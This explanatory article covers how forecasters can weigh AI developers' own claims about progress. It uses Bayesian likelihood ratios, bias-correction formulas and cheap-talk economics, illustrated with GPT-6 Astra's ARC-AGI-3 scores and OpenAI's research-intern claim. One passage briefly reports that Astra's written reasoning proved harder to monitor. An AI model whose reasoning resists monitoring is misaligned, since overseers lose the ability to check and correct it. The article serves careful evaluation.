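# Weighing AI developers' statements and self-reported figures as evidence of AI progress

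## What AI developers say about themselves and why forecasters weigh it

AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and a few others. They regularly publish claims about their own systems, such as test scores, target dates for future systems, and figures for how much of the company's work the models now do. People who forecast AI progress rely on these claims because much of the information is available nowhere else, but they also have to correct for the companies profiting when others believe them. A developer's claim about its own system is a *self-report*, and forecasters disagree about how much a self-report should change an estimate of what AI can do or soon will.

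The launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 illustrates the difficulty. Two scores for the model appeared that day on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models) made of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reported 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that feeds a model its tasks, gives it tools and memory, and collects its answers. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The Provider Adapter lets a model use its own developer's context management, so Astra could carry its hidden reasoning over from one request to the next.

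OpenAI used the higher number, 99.9%, in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, and wrote that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3", meaning that the test has almost no room left to distinguish better models from worse ones. A footnote disclosed the harness. OpenAI had also argued for those settings in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its example was a game in which Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all six levels, while no frontier model on the official leaderboard got past the first. But the launch post's results table put Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for Sol, and The Next Web pointed out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, so the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%.

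All of these scores are real, but the table makes the jump look larger than it was if taken at face value. There was still a rise of 55 points from one model to the next, which a reader who dismissed the launch as marketing would have missed.

### Five kinds of statement

Unlike benchmark scores, many of the statements developers make about AI progress are not measurements. It helps to sort developers' statements into five kinds before judging how much each is worth as evidence.

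- A *target* is a result that a company says it means to reach by a date. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the company aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He added, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported in *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025), that "We may totally fail at this goal".
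- A *forecast* is a claim about what will happen. Speaking at an Amazon Web Services conference in December 2026, Altman predicted that people's expectations of AI will have "totally changed" before 2027 is out, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026).
- A *measurement* is a count or score that somebody else could repeat, given access. OpenAI, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. (An agent here is a model that works through a task on its own, and the figure counts agents' running time in eight-hour units. It tracks how much researchers use agents, and says little about how much the agents get done.)
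- An *estimate* looks like a measurement but has a judgement inside it. In a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI put its agents' success at 46% in October, up from 23% in March, on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Somebody, or some model, had to judge how long a person would have needed. For similar figures in September OpenAI had used an AI classifier to decide whether the agents had succeeded.
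- An *admission* is a statement that the company would have been more comfortable leaving out. In the Astra launch post OpenAI disclosed that its tests had found the model's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's.

Targets, forecasts, measurements and estimates are worth keeping apart because different evidence would show each to be wrong. If March 2028 passes without an automated researcher, OpenAI will have missed a target, but Altman will not have made a false prediction, because he gave no odds and allowed for failure. A forecast can be scored once its date arrives if it is specific enough, which "totally changed" is not. Anyone with access can check a measurement now. Checking an estimate requires reviewing both its arithmetic and the judgement it relies on.

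At the Astra launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believes OpenAI has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), but he left users to decide whether Astra meets their own definition (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). AGI has no agreed definition. ARC Prize uses a demanding one, the ability to acquire any skill a human can as efficiently as a human can, and stated on the same day that it was not claiming Astra is AGI. Without Brockman's own definition, forecasters can learn little from his remark except that he is impressed.

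A single passage can also mix several kinds of statement. In its September post, OpenAI wrote that "according to our measurements" it had now reached its goal of an automated research intern, and that it was making strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The first claim is a measurement, though OpenAI made it against its own definition of an intern: a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The second is a target with an unquantified report of progress. Much further down the post, OpenAI admits that over the previous six months, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully had needed at least one human intervention, which bears directly on the intern claim.

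Press reports often drop the words that show whether a statement is a goal, a forecast or a promise. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set goals that he publicly said the company might miss, but they reached many readers as forecasts or promises. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* (2025) has "full-blown AGI researchers by 2028" in its headline, although Altman had spoken of a goal and had said he would rather define an automated researcher than argue over the meaning of AGI. Rebecca Bellan's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* (2025) has "will have" in the headline but "tracking toward" in the text. The Information called the same dates, which OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki had repeated on the livestream, a "very specific prediction".

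The ARC-AGI-3 score also lost context in some coverage. The Next Web conceded that its launch coverage had compared 99.9% with 7.8% without mentioning the harness. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reported the scores with and without the adapter on launch day, and Fortune (2026) kept the phrase "according to its own metrics" when it reported the research intern claim. Forecasters should find the original wording of a developer's claim before giving it any weight.

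### What developers know and what they gain

Developers have information that outsiders can't see: unreleased models, logs of how their own staff use those models, and exact counts of the arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used in training. They decide how much of this to publish, often in a system card, the technical and safety document that accompanies a new model.

A study from November 2026 gives some idea of how much developers' unreleased information can matter. METR, an independent organisation that tests what AI models can do, got unusually deep access to Anthropic and tried to estimate how much the company's own AI was accelerating its research. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.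 (This is the pace of progress, not *uplift*, which is the factor by which AI multiplies a worker's output.) Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at released models could still argue that there had been one sudden step and no change in the underlying trend, but that this argument no longer held once Anthropic's unreleased models were included. Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow the acceleration from the public version, though this is the part a forecaster would most like to read.

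The hidden information does not always point toward faster progress. Ramez Naam, a writer who is sceptical of an imminent takeoff, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google look much less impressive than the benchmarks do. He compares them using the *time horizon*, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. He finds that the time horizon at 80% success on OpenAI's real internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's benchmark chart would predict. He also notes that Anthropic has not released comparable data. The METR study and Naam's analysis are hard to compare because they cover different companies and quantities, but both depended on information that a developer chose to share.

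Developers' statements about AI progress can also help them attract investors, customers and researchers, and influence the law. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 and rose 17% above the offer price, according to *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (The Business Times, 2026). *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* (The Next Web) places the phrase "Welcome to the AGI era" in the run-up to OpenAI's own planned listing. Altman made his forecast for 2027 on stage with the head of Amazon Web Services, at an event where the two companies announced an expanded partnership and up to $25 million in credits for customers of OpenAI's cybersecurity model. Researchers presumably prefer to work where breakthroughs seem most likely. OpenAI used its September post to argue that companies should have to track and publish their progress toward AI that improves itself,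 and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has set out a five-part vision for AI legislation. Lawmakers who accept a company's account of where AI is heading are more likely to accept its proposals.

These incentives can also favour smaller numbers. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan reexamines OpenAI's test of whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological weapon. OpenAI split the job into five stages. With GPT-4, experts did better at all five and students did better at three. Chan argues that the stages are parts of one task and that the experts' improvement was statistically significant when the stages were added together. OpenAI instead applied a correction meant for five unrelated hypotheses, which makes it harder for each result to count as significant, and reported no significant effect. Its choice of method therefore favoured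 the smaller number on a question about danger. That doesn't establish a motive, and Chan warns that misleading claims need not be deliberate, since even a model's makers find it hard to know how well it performs. But a forecaster who adjusts every self-reported figure downward would have adjusted this one in the wrong direction.

### Ignoring developers and deferring to them

One response is to treat leaders' statements as sales talk and leave them out of the forecast. There is a good case for this. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours found that company leaders expected AGI in two to five years. It described them as "obviously selected to be bullish on AI", and they also have funding to raise. Selection is a problem even if every leader is honest, because people who thought AGI was a century away mostly didn't start companies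 to build it. A poll of founders would therefore return short timelines whether AGI was near or far, so its results give a forecaster no information about which is true. On this view, a forecaster who wants expert opinion should go to academics and practised forecasters, who have less at stake in the answer.

But those groups have also made large errors. 80,000 Hours points out that published AI researchers surveyed in 2022 did not expect AI to write simple Python code until about 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest. The selection argument is also much stronger against a founder's hunch about AGI than against a specific figure. Chan answers the question in his title with "Of course not", yet he concludes that specific claims about benchmark performance "are almost always correct" and that the problem is the headlines built on them. ARC Prize's own runs support him in Astra's case,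 where the 99.9% figure was genuine but the comparison next to it was misleading.

The opposite response is to defer to insiders because they know most. Here the best evidence is probably the reaction to METR's study. By Mowshowitz's account, METR's own team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, another outside researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic had already put it at 1.5 times or more in a system card six weeks before the study came out. The insiders had been saying in public what their private data showed, and people who discounted them had to catch up. (The low end of METR's range does meet the top of Greenblatt's, so the outsiders' miss may be smaller than it looks.)

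But outsiders can defer only to what insiders say, not to what they know, and insiders' statements are not consistent. On 3 September 2026 Brockman said he believed OpenAI had reached AGI. On 6 September OpenAI wrote that an automated AI researcher was still a goal for March 2028, and that people still set its research priorities and judged which results to pursue. Both statements can be true under some definition of AGI, but a forecaster who wanted to defer to OpenAI that week would still have had to choose between them. Knowing a technology well is also a different skill from predicting it, and 80,000 Hours lists a lack of forecasting expertise and a record of excessive optimism among the leaders' weaknesses. As a compromise, it expects progress to be somewhat slower than leaders say, "but maybe only by a few years". That is a sensible adjustment to a date for AGI, but it doesn't help with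 a benchmark score or a success rate.

Both extreme positions, and to some extent the compromise, give everything a developer says the same weight. OpenAI, for example, estimated that agents succeed at 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks. Someone who ignores developers disregards one of the few public figures on the subject. Someone who defers to them may conclude that AI now does nearly half of the research, although OpenAI gave success rates in the same report of 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. How far the 46% should move a forecast depends on how much more likely OpenAI would be to publish such a figure if agents were that capable than if they were not. That ratio will be very different for a target, or for an admission, from the same company.

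## How far a biased report should move a forecast

Suppose the head of an AI company says "we are close" to an automated researcher, and a forecaster who hears this had put the chance of its being true at 20%. The forecaster needs to ask how likely the executive would have been to say the same thing if it were false. Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for revising beliefs, turns the answer into a number:

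odds after the statement = odds before the statement × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio is the probability that a developer would make the statement if the claim is true, divided by the probability that it would make the statement if the claim is false.

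Here, "close" means within two years. If the claim is true, the executive will make it with a probability of perhaps 0.9. If it is false, the executive may still make it, out of self-interest or sincere optimism, with a probability of perhaps 0.6. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, which raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.375 and the forecaster's probability from 20% to only 27%.

The result depends heavily on the 0.6. If the executive would say "we are close" with probability 0.9 whether or not it is true, the ratio is 1 and the forecast should not move. A forecaster who polls only founders is in this position. If she would say it with probability only 0.1 when it is false, the ratio is 9 and the forecast rises from 20% to 69%. Inside knowledge raises the ratio, while incentives to claim progress bring it closer to 1. So "she knows more than anyone" and "she has shares to sell" both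 bear on the same ratio, and a forecaster has to weigh them against each other.

In *Good News and Bad News*, the economist Paul Milgrom (1981) defined a signal as good news about a quantity if the signal becomes more probable as the quantity increases, and as neutral if it is equally probable at every value. An announcement can be very upbeat and still be neutral in this sense.

There is also something to learn when the executive does not say it. In the example, a leader who is close stays quiet with probability 0.1, and a leader who isn't stays quiet with probability 0.4. That ratio is 0.25, and it takes the 20% down to 6%. The expected boast moves the forecast up by 7 points and its absence moves it down by 14. (It has to work out like this: the forecaster expects to hear the boast about two times in three, and the likely small rise balances the unlikely larger fall.)

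Unwelcome admissions can move a forecast much further. Suppose a company discloses that its agents keep failing at long tasks, and that the probability of such a disclosure is 0.3 if progress is slow and 0.05 if it is fast. The admission is six times as likely if progress is slow, so a forecaster who had put fast progress at 20% should now put it at 4%. For a forecaster starting at 50%, "We are close" raises the probability of fast progress to 60%, while the admission cuts it to 14%. It would take more than four independent statements like "We are close" to cancel one such admission. The size of the update depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so an admission can be strong evidence even if companies rarely make one when progress is slow.

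The forecaster needs to be sure that the company was reluctant to make the admission. A company that says its new model is worryingly good at hacking is also saying that the model is capable, and it might publish that as readily as any other boast.

Forecasters should multiply likelihood ratios only for statements that are independent. If an executive says "we are close" in ten interviews, counting each one separately at a ratio of 1.5 would raise a 20% belief to 94%. But an executive who said it in the first interview was nearly certain to say it in the other nine, so each repetition has a ratio close to 1 and is less informative than a decision to stop saying it would be.

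### Subtracting bias and reducing weight

With a benchmark score or a success rate, a forecaster usually wants to know how far off the figure is, and not just whether it is true. Statisticians handle this by splitting a reported figure into three parts:

y = θ + b + ε

- y is the figure the company reports.
- θ (theta) is the true value, meaning what a careful outsider would find on average.
- b is bias, an error that pushes the same way every time this company measures. Testing a model with unusually favourable software is an example.
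- ε (epsilon) is noise, an error that would come out differently if the company ran the same test again.

Before reading the report, the forecaster writes down a best guess and a standard deviation for each part. (If the errors follow a bell curve, the truth lies within one standard deviation of the guess about two times in three.) The guess for θ is μ, with standard deviation τ. The guess for the bias is β, with standard deviation ω. The noise averages zero, with standard deviation σ. If the three parts are independent of each other and follow bell curves, the best estimate of the truth after reading the report is

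μ + τ²/(τ² + ω² + σ²) × (y − β − μ)

The bracket on the right is the surprise, which is the difference between the report, corrected for the expected bias, and the forecaster's own guess. The fraction in front is the weight, which is the share of the surprise the forecaster should add to that guess.

Suppose a forecaster expects a new model to score 60 on some benchmark, with a standard deviation of 8, and the developer reports 75. The forecaster thinks this developer's scores run about 5 points high, with a standard deviation of 4, and that measurement noise has a standard deviation of 2.5. After subtracting the expected bias, the reported score is 10 points above the forecast. The forecast moves by a fraction of that gap equal to its own variance divided by the total variance, which is 64/(64 + 16 + 6.25), or 0.74. The new estimate is 67.4, and its standard deviation falls from 8 points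 to about 4.

That calculation includes two corrections, and people often make only one. The table gives the result of each for the same report of 75.

| What the forecaster assumes about the developer's bias | Weight | Estimate | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (β = 0, ω = 0) | 0.91 | 73.7 | 2.4 |
| Exactly 5 points (β = 5, ω = 0) | 0.91 | 69.1 | 2.4 |
| Unknown direction (β = 0, ω = 4) | 0.74 | 71.1 | 4.1 |
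| About 5 points, give or take 4 (β = 5, ω = 4) | 0.74 | 67.4 | 4.1 |

Subtracting the expected bias changes what score the report is evidence for, whereas reducing the report's weight changes only how far the forecaster moves towards the reported score. The difference matters most when the reported score is slightly above the forecast. Had the developer reported 62, a forecaster who only reduced the weight would go up from 60 to 61.5. One who also subtracted the bias would treat the report as evidence of a true score near 57 and go down to 57.8. In this example, any reported score below 65 should lower the forecast.

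Medical statisticians have used this kind of correction for years, because they often have to combine one good trial with several weak ones. *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2009) separates a study's rigour from its relevance. A study lacks rigour if it gets the wrong answer to its own question, and it lacks relevance if its question differs somewhat from the decision-maker's. Developers' scores can have both problems. Even if a company runs a coding benchmark flawlessly, a forecaster interested in real engineering work has to count the gap between the benchmark and that work as part of the bias. That gap is hard to estimate, so ω should be higher. Doubling ω from 4 to 8 in the example cuts the weight to 0.48 and the estimate to 64.8.

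### Four reports from one company

If the same developer publishes four scores on similar tests instead of one, and they average 75, the estimate rises only from 67.4 to 67.8. Averaging reduces the noise, because independent errors tend to cancel, but it doesn't reduce the bias, which is the same in all four reports. The noise term falls from 6.25 to a quarter of that, so the weight rises from 0.74 to 64/(64 + 16 + 1.56) = 0.78. The four reports provide about as much information as 1.3 independent ones, and even an unlimited number of reports from this developer would raise the weight only to 0.80.

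A forecaster who mistook them for four independent reports would use a weight of 0.92 and get an estimate of 69.2. That estimate is only slightly off. The larger mistake would be overconfidence, because the forecaster would put the remaining uncertainty at 2.3 points when it was really 3.7.

Adding one report from somebody else helps much more. Suppose an outside tester with no bias runs the model once on a small budget, so that the test has twice the noise of the developer's (a standard deviation of 5). Together with the developer's first report, that one test reduces the forecaster's uncertainty to about 3.2 points, while unlimited further reports from the developer could not reduce it below 3.6. No number of self-reports can show how much of a score is bias, because a higher true value and a higher bias produce exactly the same numbers.

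Election polls have the same problem, and far more data exist on them. Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, analysed 4,221 polls for 608 American state-level elections between 1998 and 2014. They point out that a pollster's reported margin of error typically covers only chance differences in who was sampled, and generally omits errors such as misjudging who will vote. One of the polls, which *Survey Statistics* (2026) uses to explain their model, reached 609 people in Tennessee in October 2012. Sampling chance alone gives a poll of that size a margin of about 4 points. Polling ten times as many people would cut the margin to a little over 1 point, but if the pollster misjudged who would vote, the error from that mistake would be just as large. If every pollster in the state made the same mistake, averaging their polls would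 not remove the error either.

Reports from different AI companies probably fall somewhere between those two cases. Each company has its own habits, so some of the bias is separate and averages out. But they all raise money from investors who want fast progress, and they often report scores on the same benchmarks, with the same flawed questions. Agreement among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google is stronger evidence than three reports from OpenAI, but weaker than three reports from sources with nothing in common.

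### When talk is free

The probabilities and biases so far have been assumed. Economists have tried to derive them from what the speaker and the listener each want. Three of their results are relevant to developers' claims, but each depends on assumptions that fit only some of those claims.

Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a well-informed sender and a less informed receiver who then has to act. The sender's message costs nothing and the receiver can't check it, which economists call *cheap talk*. The two want somewhat different things, and both know it. Sobel and Crawford showed that the sender then never reveals the exact truth, only which of several ranges it falls in, and that the ranges can be narrower and more numerous the closer the two sides' interests are. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect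 statements in part of the original proof and supplied a correct one. The theorem stands.)

In *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course notes, Wolitzky (2024) represents the conflict of interest as a single number. In an AI version of his model, a company's nearness to some milestone is measured from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely beforehand, and the company wants forecasters to believe a figure 10 points above the truth. Exact reports can't last, because if forecasters believed them, a company at 40 would report 50. Forecasters would then notice the exaggeration, and the numbers would lose their meaning.

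The vague messages "below 30" and "above 30" remain credible, because a company has no reason to lie about which side of 30 it is on. Forecasters guess the middle of the range they hear, which is 15 for the low message and 65 for the high one. A company at exactly 30 would like them to believe 40, which is 25 points from either guess, so it has no preference. A company below 30 does better with the low message, because the high one would overshoot what it wants people to believe by more than the low one falls short. A company above 30 does better with the high message.

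If the company wants to inflate beliefs by only 5 points, it can send three distinct messages, with boundaries near 13 and 47. If it wants to inflate them by 25 points or more, forecasters can learn nothing from what it says. The highest message is always the vaguest. In the two-message case, it covers everything from 30 to 100, and a phrase like "we are close" may well cover a similar range.

But this assumes the company doesn't want forecasters to believe too much. Wolitzky notes that if a sender wants the same response whatever the truth is, no message of this sort can carry information. It isn't clear which description fits AI developers better. A company raising money may want people to rate its progress as highly as possible. But a company with paying customers loses some of them if its models disappoint, and one that persuades lawmakers its systems are about to become dangerous may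 get rules it doesn't want.

Cheap talk can also fail just because everyone expects it to. There is always an equilibrium (a situation in which nobody gains by changing only their own behavior) where the receiver ignores every message and the sender, knowing this, sends messages that carry no information. If forecasters dismissed everything developers said, developers would have less reason to say anything accurate.

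A seller's comparison of its own products is easier to believe than its praise for them. Wolitzky describes an example from the economists Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a buyer will take at most one of two products and the seller doesn't mind which. The buyer learns nothing from "Both are excellent", because the seller would say it whether or not it was true. "The first is better than the second" is credible, because the seller gains nothing by getting the order wrong. In their example, this comparison raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds, and the buyer gains as well. OpenAI's separate success rates for different research tasks are somewhat like this. A forecaster might doubt the rates themselves and still accept that agents are much better at monitoring training runs than at writing the code that serves models to users. The argument is weaker when a company wants one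 product to look better, for instance because it has just put that product on sale.

### What silence means

Suppose instead that a company cannot lie but can leave things out. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses the example of a monopolist who sells boxes of up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box, and any number on the label must be true. If the label is blank, a buyer can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples inside could have written "at least three" and charged more. For the same reason, "at least six" must mean exactly six. A seller who expects buyers to reason this way does best to print the full number, even if no law requires it and buyers have no experience with the seller.

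Milgrom reached the same conclusion for a salesman who can withhold any data but cannot misreport it. The buyer's best response is what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavourable.

It is usually too harsh to assume a terrible score when a system card leaves out a well-known benchmark. This reasoning implies that a forecaster should do so, but several of its assumptions fail in that case.

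A seller's silence proves bad results only if the buyer knows that the seller has results to disclose. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* considers a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive, which lets a seller with bad results keep quiet and pass for one with no results. The likelihood ratio measures how much evidence silence still provides. Suppose a model is equally likely to be strong or weak on a benchmark missing from the company's report, that the company would publish a strong score and hide a weak one, and that there is a 40% chance it never ran the test. A strong model then goes unreported with probability 0.4 and a weak one with probability 1, so the chance that the model is strong falls from 50% to 29%. If the chance that the company skipped the test is only 10%, it falls to 9%. A company that published the benchmark for its previous model is less likely to have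 skipped it, so forecasters should treat a missing score from that company as stronger evidence of weakness.

To correct for a biased report, readers have to know the direction of the bias. An apple seller always wants buyers to expect more apples, but an AI developer has conflicting incentives. Its investors may want to hear that progress is fast, the same news may alarm regulators, and it wants to hide its methods from competitors. When Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of what might slow the acceleration of its research, a reader who wanted to assume the worst would first have had to decide whether that meant serious obstacles or hardly any.

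The statement also has to be checkable. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which no one can verify because "best" is not clearly defined. Benchmark scores are more like the diamond's weight, at least when outsiders can run the model under the same conditions. "We have reached AGI" is more like the doctor's claim, and is therefore cheap talk.

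### Reputation as a check

AI developers can exaggerate most of their claims, but doing so may hurt them later, partly because people may stop believing them. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models a listener who is unsure of a speaker's motives and can judge them only by the speaker's conduct. Speakers become credible by being repeatedly accurate and useful, which gives even a self-interested speaker a reason to tell the truth for a while. But the model also covers times when such a speaker gains more by using a good reputation to mislead.

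Suppose a company gains 10 from an exaggeration today and would lose 50 in credibility if found out. On average it comes out ahead unless the chance of detection is above 20%. Concern for reputation is therefore a good deterrent against exaggerating a score on a public benchmark, where outsiders may rerun the test within days, but a poor one for claims about a loosely defined goal two years away, especially if the speaker has already said that the company might miss it. A share listing or a very large funding round raises what a company can gain from one flattering claim without making detection more likely. A company's record of accurate small claims is then weaker evidence about the big one, because the trust that record earned is what makes exaggerating the big claim worthwhile.

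*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) finds that when speakers have some reason not to lie, but not enough to stop them, they almost always exaggerate how good they are. Listeners expect this and mark the claims down, so on average they aren't fooled. But a speaker has no incentive to stop exaggerating, because listeners would mark down an honest claim too and believe too little. In the benchmark example, the forecaster would still take off 5 points for bias if the developer's true and reported scores were both 75.

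Kartik gives the example of stock analysts who tend to overrate the shares of companies that do business with their banks. In his model, they would do this less if more of their pay depended on accuracy. He also finds that speakers with little to boast about reveal their true position, while those near the top cluster at the highest claims. Forecasters may therefore learn quite a lot from differences between modest claims, but should expect to learn less from differences between the highest ones.

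β is the inflation a forecaster expects from a given kind of claim. It should be larger where a developer can exaggerate with little risk, which is a firmer basis for setting it than a general belief that companies exaggerate. A forecaster can reasonably use a β near zero for a score that anyone can reproduce and a large β for the same company's internal productivity figure.

### The parameters are guesses

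The main objection to this method is that nobody knows β or ω, and the likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.6 are made up too. The formula is correct, but with made-up inputs it gives an answer to one decimal place that doesn't justify that precision. The forecaster might have done better to take the reported figure and add a warning.

But taking the reported figure at face value is also a guess. It corresponds to the first row of the table above, where both the expected bias and the uncertainty about it are zero. This gives an estimate of 73.7 and implies that the true score is known to within about 2.4 points, which is the most confident position in the table and the least supported. A guess of 5 for the bias is closer than zero whenever the developer's true average bias is above 2.5. The estimate is also not very sensitive to this guess, since raising β from 2 to 8 lowers the estimate only from 69.6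 to 65.2. The formula can include the warning too, because ω sets how strong it is.

Medical statisticians have proposed two ways to guess how biased a trial is. One is to take the likely bias from large collections of past studies, and the other is to ask experts to judge each trial. Rhodes, Turner and colleagues compare the two in *Agreement between data-based and opinion-based predictions of biases affecting randomised trials*. Experts have their own biases, which Manzi and Forster address in *Biases in Bias Elicitation*. For AI developers, the equivalent of past studies is the set of cases in which someone outside the company measured the same thing. Such cases are much more common for benchmark scores than for figures on internal productivity.

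Experience in medicine also suggests that correcting for bias will affect a forecast's uncertainty more than its central estimate. When Turner and colleagues used experts' opinions to adjust a group of studies on antenatal care, only one of which was a randomised trial, the combined estimate shifted by about 10%, while its variance (the square of the standard deviation) almost tripled. The estimate moved away from "no effect", so on balance the experts thought the studies had understated the treatment's effect. Someone who assumed that bias always inflates results would have adjusted in the wrong direction, as with OpenAI's GPT-4 biology test.

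A more serious problem is that forecasters can choose the parameters to suit themselves, for example by picking a larger β after reading a result they dislike. To prevent this, they should write down β and ω for each kind of claim before the report arrives, and use the same values for companies they like and companies they don't. They should also check where their starting guess came from. If the 60 in the example was based on the developer's earlier scores, it already includes part of the bias, and the formula's assumption that the guess and the bias are independent is false.

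The bell curve is also a guess, and it is risky for surprising reports because the forecaster accepts the same share of every surprise, whether the report is 10 points above expectation or 40. Real biases are sometimes very large, usually because a company changed the test conditions. Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores, for example, were 37 points apart on the same day. A forecaster who had allowed for a bias of 5 points, give or take 4, would have considered that gap practically impossible. When a report is that far from expectation, the forecaster should find out how the company ran the test before applying any formula.

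## Timelines and targets read as intentions

When OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it wanted an automated AI researcher by March 2028, it was describing a plan, which doesn't measure how far the company has got. A forecaster can correct a benchmark score for bias because the model has a true score, even if nobody outside the company knows it, but a date for something that hasn't happened yet has no true value to correct towards.

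Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, presented the dates this way himself, saying that OpenAI "absolutely may be quite wrong" about them, but that "This is currently how we plan and organize." Ryan Greenblatt quotes these remarks in a November 2025 post for Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where he works.

### What a target is evidence of

Targets are fairly good evidence of where money, staff and computing power will go. In March 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) reported that OpenAI was refocusing its research on this one goal. The company had announced the goal alongside a plan to spend about $1.4 trillion on computing. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, Altman wanted the automated researchers to run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation.

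Anthropic's spending fits its stated direction too. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz reads the document the company filed in October 2026 before selling shares and finds that its core business plan is "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI. He puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. One contract, with SpaceXAI, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. A company that signs contracts like these is probably sincere about its aim, but it would owe the same money if it failed to achieve it.

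Forecasters can also learn from targets what a company thinks is worth promising, and to whom. Bellan reported that OpenAI announced its two targets on the day it completed its conversion to a public benefit corporation. OpenAI restated the 2028 goal in June 2026, on the day it confidentially filed for a share listing, and the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 doubted in *奥特曼押注2028* (2026) that this was a coincidence. The goal may still be sincere, but the timing suggests that OpenAI chose those days for business reasons, so forecasters shouldn't assume that a research breakthrough prompted either announcement.

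A target date does not show how likely a company is to meet it. One company might set a date that it has an 80% chance of meeting, and another might choose the same date with a 20% chance because an ambitious deadline makes people work faster. Since either company could announce "March 2028", the likelihood ratio for the announcement is close to 1, though probably a little above it, because a company that thought automated research was decades away would be unlikely to reorganise around it. The effort that follows the announcement may also bring automated research sooner, but a forecaster who has already counted the extra money and staff would be counting that effort twice by moving the forecast again because of the date.

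### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said it had met the earlier of its two targets, an automated research intern. Its descriptions of both targets had varied over the preceding year. In this table, the October 2025 descriptions come from The Decoder's account of Pachocki's presentation, the March ones from Heaven, and the June wording from *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026).

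| Date | Goal for September 2026 | Goal for March 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | A system with the capabilities of a research intern, to speed up human research significantly | A fully autonomous researcher that can run independent projects |
| March 2026 | An "autonomous" intern for tasks that would take a person a few days | A full research system made of many agents |
| June 2026 | Not mentioned | AI "may" do "a significant fraction" of research in tandem with people |
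| September 2026 | A system for well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a few days | A researcher that can work under human supervision |

The "few days" standard was public six months before OpenAI claimed success, so the company did not invent it to fit the result. But by September, "autonomous" had become "under human direction", and the tasks were now "well-defined". Some of the October and March wording is the reporters' own, so the changes may be less deliberate than they look.

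The larger problem is that the definition doesn't set a required success rate. A system "can" carry out tasks lasting a few days if it succeeds at nine in ten of them, and arguably if it succeeds at one in ten. The text of OpenAI's September post gives no success rate for tasks of that length. The longest tasks it discusses would take a person four to eight hours, and over half of the successful ones needed human intervention. According to OpenAI's November update, agents working alone succeeded at an estimated 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, up from 13% in March.

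Those interventions don't refute the claim, since real interns also need help and the definition allows for direction. But they show how much the claim depends on the phrase "under human direction". eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* calls the system "a parallel execution layer around human researchers", which fairly describes what OpenAI's evidence supports.

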